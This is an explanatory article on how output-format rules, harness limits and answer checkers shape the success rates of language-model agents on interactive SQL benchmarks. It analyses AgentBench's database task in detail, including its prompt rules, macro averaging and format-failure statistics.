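# How output-format rules shape the scores of language-model agents on interactive database tasks

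## How an interactive database test works

An interactive database benchmark is a test in which a language model works on a live database. The model sends one command at a time in SQL, the standard language for databases, and sees each result before writing the next command. At the end it gives an answer or leaves the database changed, and a program marks the run as solved or failed. The share of solved tasks is the success rate, or pass rate. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this kind, ran 27 language models through eight environments, including a MySQL database.

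Every interactive database test also specifies how the model must format its commands and answer, and what happens if it doesn't. These rules are the test's format contract. A model can break the contract while writing good SQL, so a pass rate never measures SQL skill alone.

### Tables, queries and agents

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each table is a named collection of rows, and every row has the same named columns. An invented table, `parcels`, will serve as the example:

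| id | city | weight_g | status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oslo | 700 | sent |
| 2 | Bergen | 400 | sent |
| 3 | Oslo | 550 | waiting |
| 4 | Oslo | 900 | sent |

A query retrieves data without changing it. For example, `SELECT SUM(weight_g) FROM parcels WHERE city = 'Oslo' AND status = 'sent';` returns 1600, the total weight of the parcels already sent to Oslo. An UPDATE changes stored values in every row that meets a condition. For example, `UPDATE parcels SET status = 'sent' WHERE id = 3;` marks only the parcel with ID 3 as sent.

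Some quirks of SQL matter for scoring. According to the *Concepts* page in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, SQL does not guarantee the order of rows in a table. Two correct queries can therefore return the same rows in different orders. An UPDATE whose condition matches no rows also raises no error, according to the manual's *UPDATE* page. If someone types `id = 33` by mistake and no row has that id, the database returns a count of zero updated rows.

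A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program called the harness runs the commands it writes and feeds the results back. In a database test, the harness prompts the model, parses its replies, runs the SQL, returns the output and stops the run. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states.

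In the older kind of test, text-to-SQL, the model gets a question and a description of the tables, writes one query, and never sees it run. *HarnessSQL* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple example "How many unique customers purchased in 2023?" If the model guesses a column name, `user_id`, that doesn't exist, it fails the text-to-SQL test. In an interactive test, an agent that makes the same mistake gets the database's error message, can look up the real column name, and can try again.

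Answering in one shot and working inside a harness seem to be only partly overlapping skills. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model conventionally, without a harness. On 135 tasks from the Spider 2.0 benchmark, its one-shot accuracy rose from 2.2% to 14.1%, but its accuracy inside their harness fell from 15.5% to 9.6%. That fall is only about eight tasks, so it is weak evidence on its own. However, the same model reached 30.4% inside the harness when it was trained on full runs there.

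### The loop

A run starts with a prompt that contains the question, the format contract, and usually some description of the tables. When the model replies, the parser, the part of the harness that extracts a command or an answer from the model's text, searches the reply for the agreed pattern. If it finds SQL, the harness runs it and adds the execution feedback, which is the query result or the database's error message, to the conversation. The model's reply and the harness's response make one round (many papers call it a turn), and the model starts the next round with the earlier ones in its context.

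The loop stops when the model submits an answer or the rounds run out. Under strict rules, it also stops when the parser finds nothing it can use. *Learning to Retrieve* (2026) also lets the agent question a simulated user, and ends the run if the agent exhausts an interaction budget. The harness then makes the final check and records the task only as solved or failed.

The model receives only what the harness passes on from the database. Yang and colleagues' harness cuts long results after a set number of rows and stops any query after 60 seconds. Tasks on the same database can therefore be harder with one harness than with another.

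Feedback helps only if the model acts on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them on general question-answering tasks without SQL. In 72% of those runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of these cases no agent acted on it.

### Six design choices

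Database benchmarks differ in six rules. The right-hand column gives the settings of an invented test on `parcels`.

| Design choice | What it settles | Rule in the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Action format | How the model must write a command | One SQL statement on a line that starts with `SQL:` |
| Answer format | How the model must write its final result | A bare number on a line that starts with `ANSWER:` |
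| Penalty for a mismatch | What happens when the parser finds neither | The run ends as a failure |
| Round limit | How many replies a run may use | Five |
| Feedback returned | What the model sees after a command | The query result or the full error message |
| Checking method | How the harness decides that a task is solved | Exact match for questions, state check for changes |

Action formats can contradict each other. The prompt in *SERL-SQL* (2026), a training method for SQL agents, tells the model to put its SQL between a pair of tags and forbids Markdown code fences, the rows of backticks that set code apart from prose. AgentBench's prompt requires a code fence, so a model that fences its SQL out of habit follows AgentBench's format but breaks SERL-SQL's. Yang and colleagues avoid most of this problem with function calling, in which the model issues structured calls to named tools.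 They provide four tools: list the tables, show a table's structure, run a query, and submit.

An interactive database test can work without an answer format. In *QueryGym* (Ananthakrishanan, Kokel and colleagues, 2025), the agent transforms tables step by step, and the run ends as soon as its current table holds the same rows and columns as the target table. The environment also tolerates mistakes, since an operation that fails returns an error trace and leaves everything as it was. In the strictest tests, by contrast, one malformed reply fails the task.

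Round limits also vary widely. According to *Sports Agent* (2026), LiveSQLBench, a current benchmark on real databases, allows 30 tool calls and one submission, and gives credit only if the submitted SQL passes every test case. The SERL-SQL prompt includes the number of turns left, so the model can submit before they run out without keeping count itself.

An exact-match check accepts an answer only if it equals the stored answer, apart from differences that the checker's rules ignore, such as row order. A state check compares the database after the agent's changes with the database after the correct changes. It suits tasks that call for an UPDATE, because the agent's final message doesn't prove that the change was made correctly. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent says it has reserved a flight, and the test checks whether the reservation exists in the SQL database. To compare two whole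 tables efficiently, a harness can compute a hash of each, a short value that changes when the contents change. AgentBench does this for its insert and update tasks. If the agent must submit SQL instead of a value, the harness runs the SQL and examines the result.

### One question, five ways to fail

Suppose the invented test asks: what is the total weight, in grams, of the parcels already sent to Oslo? The stored answer is 1600.

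A run can end in the first round if the model writes the correct query in a code fence, with no line that starts with `SQL:`. The parser finds no command, and the harness records a failure even though the query would have returned 1600.

A reply can parse but contain faulty SQL. For example, the model writes `SUM(weight)` when the column is named `weight_g`, and the database returns an error. This error would fail a one-shot test, but in an interactive test it only uses up one round. The run fails only if the model does not recover, for instance because it submits 0 as its answer instead of correcting the column name.

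A careful model can run out of rounds. It lists the tables, looks at the columns, checks the spelling of the city names, checks the values of `status`, and runs the right query in the fifth and final round. The database returns 1600, but the model can no longer submit it.

A run can also follow every rule and still give the wrong answer. If the model omits the condition on `status`, it submits 2150, a sum that includes the parcel still waiting. Most people think of this kind of failure when they read a low score.

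In the last case, the model submits a correct result in an unacceptable form. For example, it submits `ANSWER: 1,600`, and a checker that compares text rejects it because of the comma. A correct result that the benchmark marks as wrong is a false failure. To avoid this problem, *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long tasks on web interfaces, compares numbers by value instead of as plain text. Anthropic describes a grader on CORE-Bench that penalized "96.12" because the stored answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic's staff fixed this and other faults and loosened the harness, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%.

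Total scores can make it hard to distinguish wrong answers from badly formatted ones. On the 20-step tasks that at least one model could solve, Wan and colleagues counted 219 failed runs. In 169 of them (77%), the agent reached the correct final state and failed only the check on its answer. Some of those answers had a wrong value, others lacked a field, and some agents never declared an answer in the required place. Nearly all of the 169 runs came from two of the nine simulated environments, so the share reflects those tasks more than agents in general.

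Some runs fail for reasons outside the model. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found that the model provider's content filter had crashed 26 of them. In those runs, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written.

### The pass rate as a product

Leaving crashes aside, a run has to clear four hurdles to pass. Let F mean that every reply parses, T that the run finishes within its rounds, C that the result is correct, and A that the checker accepts it. Then

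P(pass) = P(F) × P(T | F) × P(C | F, T) × P(A | F, T, C)

where the bar means "given that". The second factor, for example, is the share of runs that finish in time among those whose replies all parse. The formula is the ordinary chain rule of probability and holds whether or not the four events depend on each other. It does assume that the checker never accepts a wrong result. If it sometimes does, those runs add to the pass rate and need a term of their own.

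SQL errors do not have a separate factor. Fixing an error uses up a round, which lowers the second factor a little, while an error the model never fixes usually lowers the third.

In an invented example, 77% of an agent's runs have no malformed reply, 95% of those finish in time, 70% of those reach the correct result, and the checker accepts 95% of the correct results. The pass rate is 0.77 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 49%. A second agent would have the same pass rate if it never broke the format, ran out of time or had a correct result rejected, but got only 49% of its results right. The first agent is much better at SQL, at least on the tasks where its replies parse.

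Yang and colleagues score runs with a coarser version of this product. They multiply two marks, each 0 or 1, one for the result and one for the protocol. To earn the protocol mark, the agent must form its actions correctly, use only read-only queries, avoid needless repetition and finish within the step budget. A run that breaks any of these rules scores 0, even if its final query is correct.

### What one malformed reply costs

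The first factor, the share of runs that survive the format rules, shrinks as runs get longer. If 95% of replies are well formed and one malformed reply ends a run, about 77% of five-reply runs survive (0.95⁵). Five is a realistic length, since Liu and colleagues estimate about five rounds for one of AgentBench's database tasks.

Now let the harness allow one retry per reply, and suppose that the retry is independent of the first attempt. A reply is then lost only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Five replies survive with probability 0.9975⁵, or about 99%. The same arithmetic for other cases, with 30 replies standing for the longer budgets of current benchmarks:

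| Well-formed replies | 5 replies, error fatal | 5 replies, one retry each | 30 replies, error fatal | 30 replies, one retry each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 95% | 4% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 99% | 21% | 93% |
| 99% | 95% | over 99.9% | 74% | 99.7% |

These retries don't count toward the round limit. If they did, a run that needs five good replies would gain nothing from a retry under a limit of five, and the loss would move from the first factor to the second. Just one spare round would raise survival from 77% to about 97%.

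These calculations assume that replies are independent, which is doubtful because a model that misreads the format rules in its first reply will probably misread them in its second. In the extreme case, 95% of runs contain no malformed reply, and every reply in the other 5% is malformed. On average, 95% of replies are still well formed, but 95% of runs finish without a format failure instead of 77%, and retries don't help the rest.

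Results from other kinds of agent task also depart from the simple formula, in both directions. Wan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 completed single subtasks 94.9% of the time on average. The formula therefore predicts about 35% success on a chain of 20, but they observed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because their grading does not recheck every intermediate step. They suggest that another part arises because a model that succeeds at the early steps of a task tends to succeed at the later ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), by contrast, reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a first error. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems the right way to use the table above.

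The assumption that retries are independent is the weaker of the two. Liu and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next word, so sending the same prompt again would, in principle, produce the same malformed reply. A retry can help there only if the harness changes the prompt, most simply by adding a message about what was wrong. Its chance of success then depends on that message and on how well the model follows it.

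## AgentBench's database task: rules and scoring

In AgentBench's database task, a reply that fits none of the patterns in the prompt ends the run, while a faulty SQL statement returns an error message and the run continues. The details of the task's data, prompt and checks, which Liu and colleagues describe in Appendix C of their 2023 paper, largely determine what a score on the task measures.

### Where the tasks come from

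The tasks are based on five published datasets of questions about tables: WikiSQL, WikiTableQuestions, SQA, HybridQA and FeTaQA. None of these datasets includes tasks that require changing a table, so Liu and colleagues added some with the help of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. They also wanted new material because the tested models might have been trained on the old questions.

Given a table's header and existing rows, gpt-3.5-turbo wrote ten more rows. It next wrote five INSERT statements for the table and five UPDATE statements based on those inserts. It then reworded the instructions, changing their length or order but not their meaning. The team kept only statements that passed unit tests (small automatic checks). These tests can show that a statement runs, but they can hardly show that the reworded instruction still describes it. The appendix mentions no human check of the wording.

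Each item contains an instruction, the table's name, column names and contents, and the correct answer. The three types of item are select, insert and update. Select items ask a question, and the correct answer is stored as text. Insert and update items ask for a change to the table, and the correct answer is stored as a hash of the correctly changed table. The select questions cover counts, minimums, maximums, averages, sums, rankings and comparisons, plus a category for everything else.

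In the 2023 version, this process yielded 1,599 entries, with a development set of 60 items and a test set of 300. The version Liu and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2024 gives the final dataset as 300 entries. The test set has 300 items in both versions, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the scores. More importantly, the team withheld the test items in 2023 but described all the datasets as public in 2024, so newer models may have seen the test items in training.

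### The rules in the prompt

The prompt sets these rules:

1. In each round the model explains its thinking and then either operates on the database or answers.
2. To operate, it writes `Action: Operation`, followed by SQL in a Markdown code fence marked `sql`.
3. The SQL must be on one line, "without any other comments".
4. The model may run one statement per round. If a reply contains several SQL fences, the harness runs only the first.
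5. To answer, the model writes `Action: Answer` and, on the next line, `Final Answer:` with a list of quoted items in square brackets.
6. It should not write the answer pattern until it is sure.
7. The answer must be "exactly the same as the correct answer". If the task was to change the table, the answer field "can be anything".
8. If a reply matches none of the patterns, the harness will judge the run "as FAIL immediately".

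Under rule 7, the content of the answer doesn't matter after a correct UPDATE, but the model still has to write the answer pattern to finish the run. A model that makes the change and then writes "Done!" breaks rule 8.

The prompt includes templates for both actions but no complete example of a run. Four other AgentBench environments (operating system, knowledge graph, household tasks and web shopping) each give the model at least one worked example. Liu and colleagues say the operating-system example is there to help agents format their replies. The database task lacks this help, even though a format error ends the run. Its prompt also doesn't state how many rounds the model has, whereas the knowledge-graph prompt gives a limit of 15 actions.

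*DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies how agents cope with unclear instructions, reuses AgentBench's database prompt and its rules almost word for word to test much newer models, such as GPT-5.2. A second version adds a third action, which lets the agent ask the user for clarification. AgentBench's current release has used function calling since October 2025, but its older versions still use the text rules.

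### What the harness does during a run

For each item, the harness builds an SQL script from the table's contents and uses it to set up a MySQL database. The database runs in a Docker container that isolates each task from the others, so the model can issue any SQL statement, including one that destroys the table.

The model starts without the table's rows, so it has to query the database to find out how a date or a team name is written, or whether a number has a comma in it. In the one complete opening that Liu and colleagues print, the model gets the question, the table's name and the column headers.

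The harness runs each statement and returns the raw output. In the same transcript, a query for one number returns `[('1',)]`, which is how Python prints a list of one row with one value. The model has to extract the 1 and rewrite it as `["1"]`. The quotation marks around the 1 also suggest that the column holds text. If so, sorting it would treat 9 as greater than 10, and a model that had seen only the headers would not know this.

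Each new prompt contains the conversation so far, which the harness trims to about 3,500 tokens. Because models split text into tokens differently, the harness uses a rough count: a word of *n* letters counts as *n*/6 tokens, rounded up, and other non-blank characters count as one each. If the total is too high, the harness keeps the first message, removes the oldest replies together with the responses to them until the rest fits, and adds a notice with the number of omitted messages.

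Suppose the first message has 900 tokens and the model has sent four replies of 150 tokens each. The first reply printed the whole table, which took 2,600 tokens, and the other three responses took 100 each. The total is 900 + 600 + 2,600 + 300 = 4,400 tokens, which is too many. Removing the first reply and its response leaves 1,650. The remaining history includes the rules and the question but not the table. The procedure always keeps the latest response, so it can't fix an overflow caused by one huge result at the end. The operating-system prompt includes a warning that the harness will cut long output, but the database prompt does not.

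Liu and colleagues do not give the round limit for the database task. They estimate that a database task takes about five rounds to solve and an operating-system task about eight, which is also the default limit for the operating-system task.

### How the harness checks the result

For select items, the checker compares the model's list with the stored answer. It ignores order but otherwise requires an exact match, with one exception. If the answer is a single number, the checker accepts every equivalent way of writing it. The appendix gives 5, "5.0" and "+5" as examples but doesn't specify whether a number with a thousands separator, such as "1,600", also counts as equivalent. The exception covers only single numbers, so a list of two numbers presumably has to match as text.

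For insert and update items, the harness applies the state check, which compares table hashes. Any SQL that produces the right table passes. The check also catches side effects, such as an UPDATE that fixes the right row and damages another. But text values must match exactly. If the correct statement stores a stadium's capacity as "45,000" and the model stores "45000" in a text column, the hashes differ and the item fails.

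### The macro average

The task's overall success rate is a macro average. The harness first computes the success rate for each of the three types, then takes their mean:

score = (select rate + insert rate + update rate) / 3

Each type counts for one third of the score, however many items it has. Liu and colleagues give the rates by type for two models. They also had Anthropic's Claude 2 re-annotate a small batch of insert and update items to check whether gpt-3.5-turbo's role in writing the originals had biased the results.

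| Model and items | Select | Insert | Update | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original items | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32.0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, original items | 21% | 23% | 66% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4, Claude 2's items | – | 27% | 66% | – |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, Claude 2's items | – | 19% | 92% | – |

On the original items, gpt-3.5-turbo has the higher score, although GPT-4 did better on both select and insert. The whole lead comes from updates.

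A plain average can rank the models differently from the macro average. If each model kept its rates on an invented test set of 200 select items, 100 inserts and 50 updates, gpt-3.5-turbo would solve 42 + 23 + 33 = 98 of the 350 items, or 28%, and GPT-4 would still solve 32%. GPT-4 would then lead by 4 points on the plain average but still trail by almost 5 on the macro average.

The two averages are probably the same on the real test set. All 29 published database scores are multiples of a third of a percentage point, as expected if each type had 100 items. The choice starts to matter when someone uses only part of the set. Bao and colleagues, for example, kept 159 database tasks that at least two of three reference models had solved. Such a filter can change the mix of types. It can also remove tasks with easy SQL if the reference models broke the format on them.

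Liu and colleagues conclude that substantial bias is unlikely, because the two models show a similar pattern on both sets of items. That seems right for the ranking. gpt-3.5-turbo did better on Claude 2's updates than on the original ones, so its lead doesn't seem to come from having written the test. But GPT-4's success rate on updates rose from 32% on the original items to 66% on Claude 2's. Unless the small batch was unusually easy by chance, the level of the scores depends heavily on how the items were written.

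AgentBench's overall score combines the database score with scores from seven other environments. AgentBench divides a model's score in each environment by the average for the models in the original test, then takes the mean of the eight results. The average was 13.0 for the database task and 30.7 for web shopping, so a database point adds more than twice as much to the overall score as a shopping point. Format failures lower the database average, which increases the weight of each database point.

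### One run, with small changes

The invented `parcels` table from the previous section shows how the rules work together. The question is again how many grams the parcels already sent to Oslo weigh in total, and the stored answer is 1600.

The harness loads the table into MySQL and sends the model the rules, the question, the table's name and its four column headers. In the first round, the model writes a sentence about its plan, then `Action: Operation`, then a code block containing `SELECT SUM(weight_g) FROM parcels WHERE city = 'Oslo' AND status = 'sent';` on one line. The harness runs the query and returns the total. In the second round, the model writes `Action: Answer` and `Final Answer: ["1600"]`. The checker compares this number with the correct one and marks the task as solved.

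Each row of the next table changes one detail of this run.

| Changed detail | What happens | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| No `Action: Operation` line | The run ends as a failure in the first round | The rule on unmatched replies |
| The query follows the label but has no fence | The run ends as a failure in the first round | The rule on unmatched replies |
| The query takes up three lines | The query runs anyway | Nothing, although the prompt forbids it |
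| An earlier fence contains `SELECT * FROM parcels;` | The model gets the four rows instead of the total | The rule that only the first fence runs |
| `weight` instead of `weight_g` | The model gets an error message and can try again | MySQL |
| No condition on `status` | The model submits 2150 and fails | The answer check |
| `Final Answer: ["1600.0"]` | The task counts as solved | Nothing, because the number is equivalent |
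| `Final Answer: ["1600 grams"]` | The task counts as failed | The answer check |
| "The total is 1600", with no answer pattern | The run ends as a failure | The rule on unmatched replies |
| The model keeps querying and never answers | The run ends as a failure | The round limit |

AgentBench labels an unmatched reply Invalid Format and a run that uses up its rounds Task Limit Exceeded. It labels the runs that submit 2150 and "1600 grams" Completed, which means only that they ended normally. The labels therefore don't distinguish the second run, a false failure, from the first.

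Suppose the task is to mark parcel 3 as sent. If the model omits the condition `WHERE id = 3`, MySQL marks every parcel as sent and reports no error. Parcel 3 is the only one still waiting in this table, so the hash matches and the task counts as solved. If a second parcel were waiting, the same statement would fail the check. A state check compares only the final tables, so it can pass a careless statement that happens to produce the right result.

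### What the parser lets through

The table above lists a three-line query as one that runs, although the prompt forbids it. The evidence is a Claude 2 transcript, printed by Liu and colleagues, for a question about how many cup finals the football club Dunfermline Athletic won. Claude 2's first reply contained three SQL fences, each with a statement spread over several lines, and the `Action: Operation` label came only before the last one. The harness ran a statement anyway, and MySQL returned a syntax error because the column name contained spaces and needed backticks around it.

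Claude 2 added the backticks and got a second error, this time about the spaces in the table's name. MySQL reported this error "at line 1", although the table's name was on the second line of the statement. The harness evidently joins the lines before sending the SQL to the database, which makes the one-line rule unnecessary. The transcript doesn't show whether the harness runs the first or last fence in each reply, because both contained the same statement.

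The third query worked and returned the number of finals the club had appeared in. Claude 2 still had to look up the wins and submit an answer. If it took one round for each, the run would last five rounds, two of which failed because of missing backticks.

The parser does seem to require the label. In another transcript, GPT-4 had to change the recorded capacity for a team called the Princeton Tigers to 45,000. It explained how an UPDATE works, put a generic template with placeholder names in an SQL fence, listed the values it would fill in, and said it would now execute the operation. The reply had no `Action` line, and AgentBench presents it as a failure to follow the format. The reply also had no usable SQL, so it isn't a clean test of the label. But with the label, MySQL would have rejected the template, and GPT-4 would have had another round to fill in the real names.

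Both transcripts suggest that extra fences, line breaks and a late label don't prevent parsing, but that a missing label ends the run. A run marked Invalid Format therefore probably failed because the reply lacked something the parser needs to find an action, not because it broke one of the prompt's finer rules.

### Fatal format errors, correctable SQL errors

Claude 2 continued after two SQL mistakes, but a single format mistake ended GPT-4's run. There are reasons to design a test that treats format mistakes more strictly than SQL mistakes.

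Liu and colleagues set out to measure instruction following, among other abilities, and they state the penalty plainly in the prompt. A program that depends on a model's output also needs that output in a fixed form. The task also tests recovery from SQL errors, and they report that models that correct their own SQL score much higher on it. MySQL supplies its own error messages, but someone would have to design a response to a malformed reply.

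In my reading of the transcripts, the best argument for strictness is safety, but the harness could refuse to run unlabeled SQL without ending the run. Models often write SQL to explain something, as GPT-4 did with its template and Claude 2 did in its first two fences. A harness that ran any SQL it found might change the table when the SQL was only an illustration, and the label separates commands from illustrations.

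One argument against the asymmetry is that the penalties don't match the damage. A malformed reply ends the run at once, even though it leaves the database unchanged. A DELETE without a condition empties the table, but the run continues and the model can attempt a repair.

AgentBench is also inconsistent about malformed replies. In the household task, the harness compares an invalid reply with every permitted action using BLEU, a measure of word overlap, and carries out the closest match. That method can't work for SQL, which has no list of permitted statements. The operating-system loop is as strict as the database one and stops when a reply contains none of its three actions. A model that consistently formats its replies badly can therefore fail every database run but few household runs, and the overall score averages the two.

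Liu and colleagues speculate that models get the format wrong because it resembles, but doesn't quite match, one that some of them saw in training, so they may fall back on the familiar version. This fits GPT-4's reply, which reads like a tutorial on UPDATE. If they are right, the rule often penalizes a habit that might be corrected by a single reminder, which the test doesn't include.

The rule is reasonable for predicting how a model will do in this exact harness, with no repairs. It is a poor rule for comparing how well models work with databases, because it ended more than half of all database runs in the 2023 tests before the checker had an answer to judge. Under a milder rule, the harness could reply that it found no valid action and count the round as used, so that a missing label would carry the same penalty as a missing backtick.

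## AgentBench's results: how many runs failed on format

In AgentBench's 2023 tests, 53.3% of database runs ended as Invalid Format because one of the model's replies matched none of the required patterns. Of the rest, 37.9% ended as Completed, whether the result was right or wrong, 8.0% hit the task limit, and 0.7% hit the context limit. These are averages over 27 models with 300 test items each, so about 4,300 of the 8,100 runs failed on format. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

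Liu and colleagues give the same breakdown for all eight environments. The table shows the percentages for five of them. The last column is the average score, which for the card game and web shopping is a reward instead of a success rate.

| Environment | Completed | Invalid Format | Invalid Action | Task limit | Context limit | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.7 | 13.0 |
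| Operating system | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 | 0.1 | 10.8 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Web shopping | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 0.0 | 30.7 |
| Household | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 | 0.7 | 13.0 |

The database task has no Invalid Action runs, presumably because the model may send any SQL statement and MySQL returns an error message if it is faulty. Only two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, hit the context limit, so the 0.7% of database runs that ended this way make up about a tenth of those two models' runs on the task. In runs that hit the task limit, the models mostly repeated themselves. Across all environments, more than 90% of these runs contained two nearly identical replies within ten rounds.

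On average, 87% of AgentBench's database runs failed. About 61% of those failures were Invalid Format, 29% were Completed runs with a wrong result, and the rest hit a limit.

The 2024 conference version has the same outcome shares and the same scores for the 27 models. It adds scores for two newer models but leaves them out of the breakdown. Its explanation mentions only the strict format requirements, while in 2023 Liu and colleagues also noted that the format check allowed no retries.

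### Zero format failures in the operating-system task

The operating-system task looks like a natural control for the database task, because it also requires a label and a code fence and its harness is just as strict. Its Invalid Format share is 0.0%, even though its longer runs give a model more chances to make a format error.

The database runs may have failed on format partly because their prompt lacks a worked example. An example probably helps, but a missing example can't be the only cause of format failures, because the web-shopping prompt has one and 17.2% of shopping runs still failed on format.

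The closing step also differs. After changing something, an operating-system agent writes `Act: finish`, while a database agent must still submit an answer, even though its content doesn't matter. A model could easily skip this odd step, which would make the run fail.

Habits from training are a weaker explanation for this gap, because training data includes many tutorials with fenced shell commands as well as many with fenced SQL and no label.

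The two harnesses may also have used the labels differently. With 27 models and 144 items, an operating-system format-failure share that rounds to 0.0% allows at most one such failure in 3,888 runs. The 27 models include dolly-12b, which solved no operating-system task and had one of the worst format records overall. It is unlikely that such models almost never wrote an unusable reply, so the operating-system harness probably recorded many of those runs under another label.

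The scores also suggest that "Completed" means different things in different tasks. In the household task, the average success rate (13.0%) almost equals the share of Completed runs (13.1%), so Completed there seems to mean solved. In the operating-system task, only about 14% of Completed runs passed, compared with 34% in the database task. The operating-system questions may be harder, or the task's Completed label may include runs that would count as Invalid Format in the database task.

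The database task had far more recorded format failures, but the two tasks differ in too many ways for the comparison to show whether the cause was the task itself, its prompt or its bookkeeping.

### Did gpt-3.5-turbo really beat GPT-4?

In the 2023 test, gpt-3.5-turbo scored highest on the database task, at 36.7%, followed by GPT-4 at 32.0% and Claude 2 at 27.3%. The eight commercial models averaged 23.6% and the 19 open models 8.6%, for an overall average of 13.0%. No open model scored above 14.7%, and three scored zero.

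GPT-4 led in six of the eight environments, so its second place here is surprising. A rough significance test treats each item as an independent draw, which gives a success rate *p* on *n* items a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 2.8 points for gpt-3.5-turbo and 2.7 for GPT-4. The standard error of gpt-3.5-turbo's overall lead of 4.7 points is then √(2.8² + 2.7²), or about 3.9. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to +12 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

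This test is approximate because both models answered the same items. A paired test, which counts the items that only one model solved, would be more precise, but it requires each item's result.

The scores by type of task are more informative. If each type has 100 items, as the scores suggest, gpt-3.5-turbo's 34-point lead on updates is about five standard errors, too large for chance. GPT-4's 10-point lead on selects and inserts combined is about 2.3 standard errors. So gpt-3.5-turbo was probably better at updates and GPT-4 at selects and inserts, but these differences mostly offset each other in the macro average, which slightly favored gpt-3.5-turbo.

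An earlier draft of the paper gives a stronger reason for caution. In that draft, which covers 25 models, Liu and colleagues report database scores of 15.0% for gpt-3.5-turbo and 33.7% for GPT-4. Both drafts list the same version of each model (0613) and a test set of 300 items, but gpt-3.5-turbo's score more than doubled between drafts while GPT-4's barely changed. The increase is about six standard errors, so the items, the prompt or the harness must have changed in a way that greatly affected gpt-3.5-turbo's score but hardly affected GPT-4's. Any ranking based on this task depends on such details.

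### If the malformed runs had continued

The published averages give a simple estimate of how much format failures lowered the scores. A run that ends as Invalid Format or hits a limit fails automatically, so every success must come from a Completed run. The pass rate among Completed runs was therefore 13.0 / 37.9, or about 34%.

Suppose the harness had let the malformed runs continue and everything else had stayed the same:

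- If all of them had still failed, the average score would have stayed at 13.0%.
- If all of them had passed, it would have been 13.0 + 53.3 = 66.3%.
- If they had passed at the same rate as the Completed runs, it would have been 13.0 + 0.34 × 53.3, or about 31%.

The estimate is 31% if every rescued run would have reached an answer, but about 28% if rescued runs would have hit the limits as often as the others did.

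A bigger problem is selection. Models that are worse at SQL probably also break the format more often, so the Completed runs come disproportionately from better models. In an invented example, a strong model has 80 Completed runs out of 100 and passes 32 of them, while a weak model has 10 Completed runs out of 100 and passes one. Together they pass 33 of 90 Completed runs, and applying that 37% rate to all 200 runs gives an average score of 37%. But the strong model passes 40% of its Completed runs and the weak one 10%, so the average would be only 25% if each kept its own rate across all its runs.

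The real data show signs of this selection. Across all eight environments, 6.0% of the commercial models' runs and 10.4% of the open models' runs ended as Invalid Format. The four models that scored below 1% on the database task had an average Invalid Format rate of 16.8%, compared with 7.7% for the other 23. The 31% estimate is therefore probably too high. The realistic figure could be lower still if a model breaks the format more often on harder questions, because its rescued runs would then pass less often than its Completed ones.

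### What the breakdown by model adds

The breakdown by model covers all eight environments together, but it still sets a ceiling for the database task. If each environment counts for one eighth of a model's total, the database share can't be more than eight times the total. For example, only 0.9% of codellama-7b's runs ended as Invalid Format, so at most 7% of its database runs did. (If the totals weight environments by their number of items instead, the ceilings are even lower.)

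The last column below shows the highest score each model could have reached if its malformed database runs had passed at the same rate as its other database runs.

| Model | Database score | Invalid Format, all environments | Invalid Format in database task, at most | Score at the model's own pass rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 36.7% | 4.8% | 38% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 32.0% | 4.3% | 34% | 49% |
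| Claude 2 | 27.3% | 6.4% | 51% | 56% |
| chat-bison-001 | 19.7% | 1.6% | 13% | 23% |
| llama-2-70b | 13.0% | 5.1% | 41% | 22% |
| codellama-7b | 12.7% | 0.9% | 7% | 14% |

Format failures can't explain the low scores of codellama-7b or Google's chat-bison-001. At least 80% of codellama-7b's database runs failed for some other reason. For the top three models, the upper limits on format failures are high enough that these failures could have lowered their scores a lot and determined their order.

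GPT-4, for example, solved 34 fewer updates than gpt-3.5-turbo, again assuming 100 items of each type. If all of those were format failures, they would make up 11% of its database runs, well under the ceiling of 34%. The one malformed GPT-4 reply in the paper is from an update task. That is only a hint, but a few missing lines of boilerplate could account for gpt-3.5-turbo's entire lead.

Averaging AgentBench's published Invalid Format shares over the eight environments gives an overall rate of 13.6%, but averaging them over the 27 models gives 9.1%. The two averages should be the same. The method seems right, because it gives nearly equal averages for runs that hit the task limit (33.4% and 33.3%). Weighting environments by their number of items makes the Invalid Format gap larger.

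To close the gap, the shares for the database task, the card game and web shopping would have to fall by 36 points in total. If the whole error were in the card game's share, the database task's 53.3% would stand. If it were in the database share, the true figure would be about 17%, and the upper end of the range above would fall from 66% to about 30%. Both sets of figures also appear in the conference version. The published 53.3% is therefore less certain than a figure given to one decimal place would suggest.

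### Two transcripts: a missing label and missing backticks

GPT-4's malformed reply to the Princeton Tigers task was close to a solution. It lacked an `Action` label and its SQL was only a template, but GPT-4 correctly named in prose the table, the column, the new value and the condition that selects the team.

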